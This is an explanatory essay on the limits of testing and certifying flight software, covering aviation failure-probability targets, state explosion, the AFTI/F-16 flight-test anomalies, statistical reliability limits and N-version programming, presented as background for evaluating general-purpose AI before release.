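# Why flight software could not be tested exhaustively, and what that implies for evaluating AI before deployment

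## What must be shown before flight software may carry passengers?

Flight software is the set of programs on an aircraft's computers that steer it, navigate, manage its fuel and warn its crew. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must certify it, which means formally finding that the aircraft, including its software, meets the safety rules. The regulator has to decide whether the software is safe enough from evidence that covers only a tiny part of what it may encounter in decades of service. People who release general-purpose AI now face a similar decision. The term covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models, and the systems built on them. Some of the evidence for releasing a model comes from pre-deployment evaluation, in which its developer or an outside group tests its abilities and behaviour before anyone puts it to use. Aviation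 regulators faced this problem earlier and wrote down their answer.

### What the regulator certifies

Aircraft are regulated in the United States by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and in Europe by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Before EASA, European national regulators worked together through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software on its own. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that this is because many dangerous situations arise from unforeseen interactions, often after a fault, between systems that seemed separate. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats to retract during takeoff. Slats are the panels at the front of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. Someone reviewing only the slat controls would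 have had little reason to ask about thrust reversers. Suppliers of reusable software, such as operating systems, may carry some of their approval data from one aircraft project to the next, but the software still doesn't get its own certificate.

So the analysis starts with the whole aircraft and works down. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's functions and asks what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong, or acted when it should not. Rushby notes that stopping is often the least serious of these. Pilots would notice a blank display, but they could easily trust one that showed a believable false altitude.

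Each bad outcome then goes into one of five categories. The table lists the categories from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), with the frequency the agency will accept for each.

| Failure condition | Effect | Accepted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
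| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to work reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
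| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | None |

The most important row here is the top one, "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. The guidance adds a number, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, as an aid to judgement. This is an average, the predicted number of occurrences over the life of the fleet divided by all the hours the fleet will fly. The FAA can accept a calculated value up to three times higher as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

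Separately from the number, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a manufacturer can't normally get around this by arguing that the failure is very rare. The FAA allows exceptions for failures that are physically too implausible to take seriously, and for failures that would do harm only in conditions that are themselves extremely remote. *System Design and Analysis*, from the JAA, the European regulator, says of a clean record that it "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

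The current US rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024. It revised criteria dating from 1970, set stricter requirements for failures that stay hidden for more than one flight, and brought the US text closer to the European one.

### Where one in a billion comes from

There are two ways to arrive at the figure. Rushby sets out one that starts from the size of a fleet. Suppose that a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of a type, that each flies 3,000 hours a year, and that they stay in service for 33 years:

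100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems and that each system has 10 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, which makes 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its 10⁷ hours without a catastrophe, the whole aircraft has a budget of about one in 10⁷ per hour, and each condition gets a hundredth of that:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A condition exactly at its limit has about a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's lifetime, which fits the phrase "not expected to occur" well enough. But a hundred such conditions would produce one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The budget makes a catastrophe unlikely over the fleet's lifetime only if most of the conditions stay well below their limits or there are far fewer than a hundred of them.

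The regulators' own account starts from the accident record instead. The JAA estimated that serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours and attributed about 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so system failures of all kinds combined should cause a serious accident no more than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that target without analysing every system on board and adding up the results. The JAA therefore assumed ("arbitrarily", in its own word) that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and gave each an equal share of the target, which is again 10⁻⁹ per hour.

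The FAA traces this reasoning to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators set the 10⁻⁷ ceiling for all of the airliner's catastrophic system failures combined, with no limit for individual failures. They later divided it by a hundred in their general airworthiness requirements to set a limit for each failure, after finding on Concorde how onerous it was to analyse every hazard for a collective total. The FAA adopted the approach in September 1982.

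The two derivations agree, but they don't really confirm each other, since both divide by the same assumed number of failure conditions, one hundred. The fleet assumptions are also out of date. Rushby points out that recent aircraft types have fleets of thousands, and that these aircraft fly more hours and stay in service longer than was assumed. Even with the originally assumed hours per aircraft, a fleet of 1,000 would fly about 10⁸ hours. If a hundred failure conditions each occurred at the maximum allowed rate, about ten catastrophes would be expected over that time.

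The FAA keeps the 10⁻⁹ figure because, in its view, the combination of numbers, engineering judgement and designs that tolerate failures has continued to give acceptable safety in service. The agency does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate. It applies the figure to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. This seems a fair defence of the figure as a design discipline, but it leaves open what the figure could mean for software, which has no failure statistics to feed into the calculation.

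### Why software does not fail as hardware does

For hardware, engineers can calculate a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour without testing for a billion hours. They measure how often a part fails, install more than one, and multiply the probabilities. If each of two pumps fails about once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation depends on independence, which engineers can often reasonably argue for when the pumps have separate power supplies, separate locations and regular inspection.

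Software fails for different reasons than hardware, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Hardware wears out, breaks, or is disrupted by its surroundings, for example by electromagnetic fields or alpha particles. A program's faults are mistakes that people made in writing the requirements, the design or the code, and they are present from the first day until somebody finds and removes them. Butler and Finelli concede that in one sense it is meaningless to speak of the reliability of software at all, because a program either meets its specification or it doesn't.

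Software failures look random to a flight crew because the inputs are random. A flight control program typically runs 10 to 100 cycles a second. In each cycle it reads its inputs, combines them with values stored from earlier cycles, and produces an output. Nearly all of these combinations may be harmless. One that triggers a fault may produce a wrong output at once, or it may leave a wrong value in memory that causes a bad output later, when the original trigger has gone. In slides with the same title as his paper, Rushby says that a bug that causes a failure is certain to do so whenever similar circumstances recur, and that chance enters only through the circumstances. Software can therefore have a failure rate, but the rate depends on the flying as well as the program, and may change if the flying does.

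Several of the usual protections against hardware failure work less well for software. Mechanics cannot prevent a program's failures by inspecting it for wear or replacing it before it gets old. Running a second copy on a second computer protects against the failure of one computer, but both copies contain the same faults and, given the same inputs and the same memory, will make the same mistake at the same moment. Because the copies do not fail independently, their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied as they were for the pumps. The FAA counts failures that share a cause as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe. Long service without trouble may mean that the program has no dangerous fault, or that the combination of conditions that would trigger one has not yet occurred.

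The JAA concluded that it is not feasible to assess how many software errors, or what kinds, remain after design, development and test, so its methods for failure probabilities do not in general apply directly to software. It instead referred manufacturers to DO-178, the industry guidance that regulators normally use to approve airborne software. Under DO-178, manufacturers supply evidence of disciplined development and checking instead of the failure rate used in hardware analysis. RTCA, a US body that brings industry and regulators together to draft such guidance, issued DO-178 in 1982 and revised it as DO-178A in 1985 and DO-178B in 1992, according to Rushby. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) dates the current version, DO-178C, to 13 December 2011. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but not the only one,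 so manufacturers may propose another.

### Two kinds of checking, and what a test can tell

To show that software is correct, rather than estimate its failure rate, engineers must know what it has to be correct about. They begin the safety analysis with the aircraft and work down through its systems and subsystems, but they stop at some level. Below that level, they write requirements for each component and insist that its builder implement them correctly. Rushby treats software as such a component, so two different checks must succeed before anyone can trust it.

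Verification checks that the software meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. For a program that moves fuel between an aircraft's tanks, the requirements specify which pumps should run and when, and verification establishes that the code runs them accordingly. Validation must establish that pumping fuel this way keeps the aircraft balanced, avoids overstressing its structure and keeps every engine supplied. A program can pass verification and still be dangerous if it correctly implements a mistaken requirement, and more tests against that requirement will not reveal the mistake.

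Even verification is hard, because a program's response depends on its state as well as its current inputs. A program's state is everything it has stored at a given moment that can affect what it does next. For the fuel program, this might include the last few gauge readings, which valves it has commanded open, and whether it has already warned the crew of a leak. The same gauge reading can correctly lead the program to pump fuel in one state and sound an alarm in another. A tester therefore learns little from testing an input without knowing the program's state when it received that input.

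A program is deterministic if the same inputs, from the same known starting state, always produce the same behaviour, and nondeterministic otherwise. Tests are more informative when a program is deterministic. If it passes a test, it will pass that test again as long as the program and the computer stay the same. If it fails, engineers can reproduce the failure and look for the cause. One pass by a nondeterministic program shows only that it can behave well in that case.

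If testers could settle every case in this way, the lack of a failure rate would hardly matter for verification. Exhaustive testing would mean running the program on every possible combination of input and state and comparing the results with the requirements. Engineers have traditionally relied on such tests, together with direct inspection, for simple equipment with few functions, and the FAA still considers them suitable there. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system and the systems it connects to, or impractical, because it would require too many tests.

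## Why can flight software not be tested in every state?

Each additional input multiplies the number of cases a program can meet, while each additional test computer only adds to the number a tester can run. Even a program with few inputs can therefore have too many cases to test.

### Counting the cases

Start with a function that takes one 32-bit number, say an airspeed reading, and gives a result that depends on nothing else. The number has 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion. A tester who could run and check a billion cases a second would finish in under five seconds. Now add a second 32-bit input, such as altitude. Every airspeed can occur with every altitude, so the counts multiply:

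2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases

Testing every combination of two 32-bit inputs at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. A thousand computers working at that rate would finish in about seven months, but a third 32-bit input would multiply the number of tests by 4.3 billion.

Unlike this function, flight software has memory. Suppose a program also stores 100 yes/no facts, such as whether the landing gear is down or whether a certain sensor has failed. These facts alone allow 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Visiting each state once, at a billion states a second, would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. An exhaustive test would also have to try every input in each state.

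A hundred bits is very little memory for a flight computer. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the computers of the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy developed together and flew in the 1980s. Each computer had about 6,000 16-bit words of working memory, which can hold so many different patterns that the number of them has more than 28,000 digits. Testers would need to cover far fewer, because the program would never produce most of the patterns, and many differences between patterns would not affect the flying. But somebody has to work out which patterns are impossible or irrelevant, which requires reasoning about the program rather than testing it.

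The number of states also multiplies when components are combined. Two components with 1,000 states each have a million joint states, and ten have 10³⁰, about as many as the hundred yes/no facts. Engineers could test each of the ten in every one of its own states with 10,000 tests and still have tried almost none of the combinations. Testing components separately would be enough if they never affected one another, but they do, which is why the FAA certifies whole aircraft.

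The order in which inputs arrive is another obstacle. Testers usually have to reach a state as the aircraft would, through a history of inputs. If they could load any state directly into memory, they would need to try each input only once in each state. The AFTI/F-16 ran its basic control cycle 64 times a second, so a single on/off switch, read once per cycle, has 2⁶⁴ possible histories in one second of flight. That is as many as there were cases for the two 32-bit inputs.

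Most of these histories cannot be ruled out just because no pilot can flick a switch 64 times a second. Faulty equipment can send requests much faster than a pilot can. On the aircraft's 15th flight, the unit that passed on the pilot's choice of control mode developed a fault and began sending 50 requests a second. The flight control system changed mode five times a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Engineers in the ground control room identified the cause, the pilot switched the unit off, and the aircraft landed safely. Mackall reports that later simulation indicated the whole digital system would have failed if the pilot had been manoeuvring at the time.

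Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion, or state explosion. The term comes from 1980s research on model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model and so becomes harder as the number of states grows.

### Why sample points were enough for analogue controls

The number of possible inputs does not by itself explain why flight software is hard to test. Analogue control systems have infinitely many possible inputs because they work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, yet engineers managed to test them at a modest number of points.

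An amplifier, a filter circuit or a mechanical linkage normally responds smoothly. A small change in the input produces a small change in the output, and engineers can put a limit on the size of that change. If a certain force on the stick moves the elevator by 4 degrees and a slightly larger force moves it by 5, a force in between will move it by between 4 and 5 degrees. So each test also gives evidence about nearby cases that were not tested.

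This inference does not hold for digital code with branches, which are instructions to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. A program might calculate the elevator command correctly except when a sensor reads exactly 40,961, where a coding error sends it down the wrong branch. Tests at 40,960 and 40,962 would both pass, because only one of the 4.3 billion possible readings exposes the fault.

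Reading the code helps testers, because they can find the branches and test both sides of each. But each yes/no branch in a row can double the number of routes through the program, so thirty of them allow 2³⁰ routes, more than a billion. A fault may appear only on a route that combines several unusual choices.

Analogue equipment differs from software in this respect only by degree. Relays and limiters also have thresholds, and one of them surprised the AFTI/F-16 team. Relays in the electrical system cut off certain power sources if the voltage passed 35 volts. The emergency power unit had worked well in ground tests at low engine speed. When a pilot turned it on in flight at high engine speed, the voltage peaked at 36 volts and the relays opened, leaving the flight computers on batteries although nothing had broken.

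Smooth behaviour within the tested range also does not show what happens beyond it. Before the aircraft's 36th flight, pilots practised a manoeuvre in a simulator. The simulator represented the effects of sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel, as a straight line and only up to 10 degrees. Sideslip stayed within 10 degrees in the simulator, but in flight it reached 14 degrees and the aircraft went out of control for about three seconds, rolling completely over and loading its tail fin beyond the design limit.

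Both surprises came from physical behaviour that engineers could afterwards describe with a few numbers. An analogue system has few enough thresholds that engineers can list them and test around each, but a large program may have thousands. In *What FM can offer DFCS Design*, a set of slides on formal methods for digital flight control systems, Rushby concludes that intuition and techniques from mechanical and analogue engineering are insufficient for complex, integrated digital systems.

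### When several computers run at once

Aircraft with digital flight controls usually carry several computers, called channels, that do the same job, and designers have to decide whether to synchronize them.

*Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes the two options. In a synchronous system, the channels exchange a timing signal at fixed points in the program to stay at the same place in their cycle. If a channel's signal does not arrive in time, the others treat that channel as failed. An asynchronous system has no such signal. Its channels start together and have nominally identical clocks, but small hardware differences make them drift apart, creating a timing difference that engineers call skew. Each channel picks up the others' data whenever it is ready.

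Skew adds a new kind of case to test, the order in which steps on different channels happen, or their interleaving. Take two channels, A and B, with two steps each. Each channel keeps its own steps in order, but the two sets can mix in six ways: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. With ten steps each, the number of ways is the number of ways to choose which 10 of the 20 places belong to A:

20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

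With a third channel of ten steps it becomes

30! ÷ (10! × 10! × 10!) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹²

or 5.6 trillion. If each order took one 64th of a second to play out, running them all would take about 2,750 years, and a real control cycle has far more than ten steps.

These figures are upper limits. The relative timing of channels with nearly equal clocks shifts gradually rather than randomly, and the order matters only where one channel uses another's data or where both read something that is changing. The worse problem is that testers often can't choose the order or tell afterwards which one occurred. The same test can then give different results on two runs, so the system is nondeterministic even though each program in it is deterministic.

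Timing faults can therefore survive much testing. HiMAT was a small, remotely piloted research aircraft whose onboard computers ran asynchronously. After a single failure in its duplicated radio link, it landed with its skids retracted but suffered little damage. In his slides, Rushby attributes this to a timing change in software that had already passed extensive tests.

### The AFTI/F-16

The most detailed account of how asynchronous operation affects testing comes from the AFTI/F-16. Its designers wanted three digital computers, rather than the four previously needed, to keep the aircraft fully usable after any two failures. The computers had an analogue backup. According to Mackall, General Dynamics, the contractor, chose not to synchronise the computers because it believed that a shared timing signal would be a single point through which lightning or electromagnetic interference could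 disable all three.

Each computer sampled the sensors independently, calculated a command for each control surface, and compared its commands with those of the other two. At first, a computer counted as failed if its command differed by more than 15% of the full range for four cycles in a row, about 62 milliseconds. In steady flight, the difference in timing between the computers hardly mattered. In a sharp manoeuvre, the stick or a sensor could move between one computer's reading and the next, so three healthy computers would compute three different commands.

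The designers responded by widening the limit as the surfaces moved faster. If a surface had moved 5% of its range in the previous cycle, the limit became 20%. This reduced false alarms but allowed larger real errors to go undetected. Even a 15% error would move the horizontal tail by 3.75 degrees, enough at low altitude and high speed to jolt the aircraft by more than 3 g, well beyond its specification.

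Before the first flight, engineers spent five months deliberately causing failures in a simulator connected to the real flight computers. They found more than 40 discrepancies. In one, a loss of power to a single computer brought down the entire digital system and left only the analogue backup. The tests let engineers remove several faults that might have killed a pilot.

The aircraft then flew for 175 hours over about a year, during which the system's in-flight monitoring detected one real failure, a displaced pin in a wiring connector, and reported 15 failures that had not happened. Mackall attributes the 15 to design deficiencies that appeared when a particular skew between the computers coincided with some feature of real flight, such as noise in the sensor signals. Some of these false reports left the aircraft with less redundancy until the pilot reset the system, and others did so for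 the rest of the flight.

Flight 44 came closest to disaster. The pilot was fully pressing a rudder pedal at about 170 knots, in a control mode that faded out pedal commands below that speed. Sensor noise and skew made the three computers' airspeed readings differ by about 3 knots, so each computer let through a different share of the pedal command. Each then used its own share as the starting value for a running total, and the three outputs moved steadily apart until every computer marked the other two as failed.

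The analogue backup should then have taken over. It did not, because the designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible and had not provided for them. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely on one digital channel. No hardware had failed. Engineers had tested those control modes on the ground for months, and the airspeed fade many times. But they had not controlled or recorded the skew and the sensor noise, and the readings in those tests had never differed enough to start the sequence.

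A smaller fault is perhaps more instructive because the testers knew where to look. One false failure came from a software switch that selected between two calculations for rolling the aircraft. Noise and skew could flip the switch in one computer and not in the others. The engineers changed the program so that the three computers would take a majority vote on the switch, and it passed extensive simulations. When the pilot repeated the original manoeuvre, the false failure came back. The new code took the vote correctly but did not use the result, so each computer still used its own value. The simulator lacked realistic sensor noise, so the computers' switch values had never differed at the moment when it mattered.

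Mackall counts this as the only software error found in flight, because he uses that term only for programs that depart from their specification. On flight 44 the program followed its specification, and the fault came from how separately designed parts worked together. Tests of the software or the hardware alone could not reveal it.

Sources differ on how much of the trouble came from the missing synchronisation. Rushby, summarising Mackall in his slides, attributes nearly all the failure indications to design oversights about asynchronous operation. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) more cautiously traces most of the in-flight anomalies to the integration of separately developed systems, and many of those to unexpected interactions between asynchronous operation and redundancy management. The cautious account fits the wider flight record better, because the trouble on flights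 15 and 36 began with a faulty unit and an inadequate aerodynamic model.

Mackall concluded that the design had become "untestable", because nobody could test every possible time relationship between the computers. The team corrected the faults one by one in software, issuing 13 releases during the flight tests, instead of rebuilding the system to run in step. For later aircraft, Mackall recommended that designers avoid random features that they cannot measure, such as asynchronous channels, and make sure that redundant computers work from the same data.

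This amounted to advice to stay with the majority. Regenie and her colleagues had noted that most digital flight control systems then flying were synchronous, including those of the F-18 fighter and the X-29A research aircraft. Keeping computers in step removes most of the interleavings and makes a test much more likely to give the same result twice, but it does not reduce the number of states in the program itself. It also requires extra hardware and software and makes the channels depend on one another. General Dynamics had rejected synchronisation because it feared the effects of lightning. Since nobody flew a synchronised version of the same system, the flight tests could not show whether that fear was justified.

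Synchronisation did not protect aircraft from other faults in their redundancy either. The X-29A compared airspeed data from a probe on its nose with data from two on its sides, and allowed a wide difference because the side readings were inaccurate in some kinds of flight. If the nose probe had failed and read zero at low speed, the system would still have accepted the reading, and the aircraft would have become unstable. According to Rushby's slides, engineers found this in simulation after 162 flights had been at risk.

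### Exhaustive testing was never the practice

Engineers always chose a sample of states in which to test flight software, even when programs were smaller.

In the AFTI/F-16 programme, trying every pair of component failures would have taken nearly 1,000 tests, so the engineers picked a subset. Mackall warns that any reduction weakens the assurance that the aircraft will respond safely. He accepts that filters whose settings vary with airspeed and altitude cannot be tested completely, and advises trying several values, including the extremes. He estimates that conventional methods would take a decade to cover all the test conditions for a system of this complexity. Cost often determined how much testing a system received, he adds, because engineers had no agreed measure of when they had done enough.

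Certification also relied on sampling. Johnson and Butler quote Mike DeWalt of the FAA, who said reviewers would "take a slice through the whole system". They might pick the control of the left aileron and follow it down through testing and the control of software versions. Johnson and Butler rightly call the resulting testing "clearly incomplete", but a reviewer who follows one function closely may learn a good deal about how carefully the manufacturer handled the rest.

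People lost hope that enough well-chosen tests could settle whether the software was safe. At the end of the 1980s, they still disagreed about how much testing could establish. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) counts methods for testing software reliability among the most controversial issues of the technological age. Some engineers hoped that testing a large enough random sample of cases would at least let them estimate the risk. Meanwhile, regulators had to decide whether to approve aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls. Brian Perry, its head of avionics, conceded that the authority could not fully verify that the software had no errors, which he called "not satisfactory" but "a fact of life."

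## Can enough hours of testing give a statistical guarantee instead?

Testers can estimate how often a program fails by running a random sample of cases, drawn in the proportions in which they would occur in real flight. They don't need to try every case or know how many states the program has. The difficulty is that, for flight software, the test has to rule out failures that occur only about once in a billion hours.

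### How long until the first failure?

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out how much testing that would take. They treat the program as a black box that takes one input after another, and suppose that each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the program takes K inputs an hour and runs for t hours, n equals Kt. When p is very small and n very large, the expression is almost exactly

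1 − e^(−Kpt)

which is the formula engineers use for parts that fail at random without wearing out. The failure rate per hour is Kp.

A program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. If the chance of a failure during that flight is to be 10⁻⁹, the chance of failure on each input, p, can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The average time to a failure would then be ten hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once on different inputs, which divides the expected time by the number of copies.

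| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The target here is ten times stricter than the FAA's, because it allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight rather than for each hour. Even with the FAA's figure, testing 10,000 copies would take more than 11 years. A test that stops at the first failure also gives a very rough estimate, so a more reliable estimate would take longer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

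### What a test without failures can show

Engineers hope to see no failures at all, and a clean test does allow a conclusion. Let p now stand for the probability of failure in one hour. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). Testers can claim 95% confidence that the true rate is below some limit if a program exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing. So they solve

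e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same rule for industrial safety systems.

To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a program therefore needs to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on a single test rig. A full year without a failure on one rig would support a rate of about 1 in 2,900 per hour.

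This calculation ignores everything else the engineers know. They may have reviewed the code closely or used parts of it before. Bayesian statistics lets them include such knowledge by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini took this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

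T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance of working for another t hours is one half. Littlewood (2000) writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a system that has worked for a certain time has a 50:50 chance of working for the same time again. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the system must already have worked for about a billion hours.

A more favourable prior can work like extra hours of testing. If earlier evidence is equivalent to B hours of failure-free running, the formula becomes (T + B) ÷ (T + B + t). An engineer who has tested for 10,000 hours and wants to claim one in a billion needs B to be 999,990,000 hours. The tests then supply one part in 100,000 of the support for the claim, and the rest comes from the engineer's prior beliefs.

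Statisticians have since looked for ways to rely less on beliefs that nobody can fully justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which an assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. This limits what tests can add. Suppose an assessor will say only that they are 90% confident the program fails on at most one use in 10,000. However many tests the program passes, the method cannot guarantee a lower failure rate, because the statement allows a rate of exactly one in 10,000.

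All these formulas also assume that test results are independent of each other. But failures may cluster, for instance when a system stays for some time in conditions that trigger a fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that ignoring this possibility can make the conclusions extremely optimistic. If every result simply repeated the one before, a million successes would provide no more evidence than one.

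### Finding and fixing faults

Programs usually improve during testing because programmers fix the faults that testers find. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extends it to predict the failure rate of the latest one, so testers don't have to test that version from the beginning.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In a program called A1, the first bug caused a failure on 98% of inputs and the sixth on 0.08%. On a logarithmic scale, the six failure rates lie roughly on a straight line, with each bug about four times rarer than the one before. If the line continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate fell below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years.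 For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Even these figures depend on the line staying straight as the failure rate falls by another eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody could check. Other programs also improve slowly, because frequent faults tend to show up early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Littlewood also cites a study of large IBM systems by Adams, in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

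For safety-critical software, Littlewood's more serious objection is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the history of earlier failures is no evidence about it. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the repair.

### Systems that testers can run fast enough

The expected test time depends on how many inputs a program receives in use and how quickly testers can run each one. Butler and Finelli calculated this time for different input rates, keeping the target of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours and assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

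| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A program that acts once a month could meet the target after a couple of weeks of testing, but flight control software reads its inputs far too often for this to help. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second may be too short for each test. A person or an automated check also has to determine whether each answer is right.

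Statistical testing is best suited to protection systems, which act only in an emergency. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has software that shuts down the reactor, and its safety case required the software to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, or calls to act. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in that figure requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and the same confidence in a rate of one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran statistical tests on this scale after the software had received its licence.

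Some programs are small enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could cover every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no flags, about 134 million cases, in under four hours. When there are too many possible inputs to test them all, testers may still be able to try every input that should trigger a safety action.

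Ashmore has a good reason for wanting a number, since it helps engineers decide which parts to improve. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails alone. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and the third component with probability 1 in 100,000. If engineers assume the software practically never fails, they will spend their effort on the third component. But if the software fails 1 time in 100, the program and backup fail together 1 time in 10,000 (assuming independence), and the engineers should have worked on those instead. A rough estimate of the software's failure probability would be enough to correct the mistake.

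Ashmore acknowledges that real-time software remains a problem. Showing a failure rate of one in a million per hour with 99% confidence would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he says stretches plausibility, and aviation's target for catastrophic failures is a thousand times stricter. His examples do show that software reliability can sometimes be measured, depending on the input rate, the input size and the target.

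### Can several programs check one another?

N-version programming is meant to give software the benefit that engineers get from duplicating hardware. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer.

If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

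3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the programs fail independently and receive one input a second, their combined failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers could check each program individually in a reasonable time. But Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the figure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar echoes, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random cases,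 with a different set for each program so that this test would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

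About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several mistakes that other students also made.

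Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They said that "classroom programmers" had followed a casual process, that 200 cases were too few for an acceptance test, and that such a small problem left little room for different solutions. In a UCLA study with stricter rules, six teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults had been identical.

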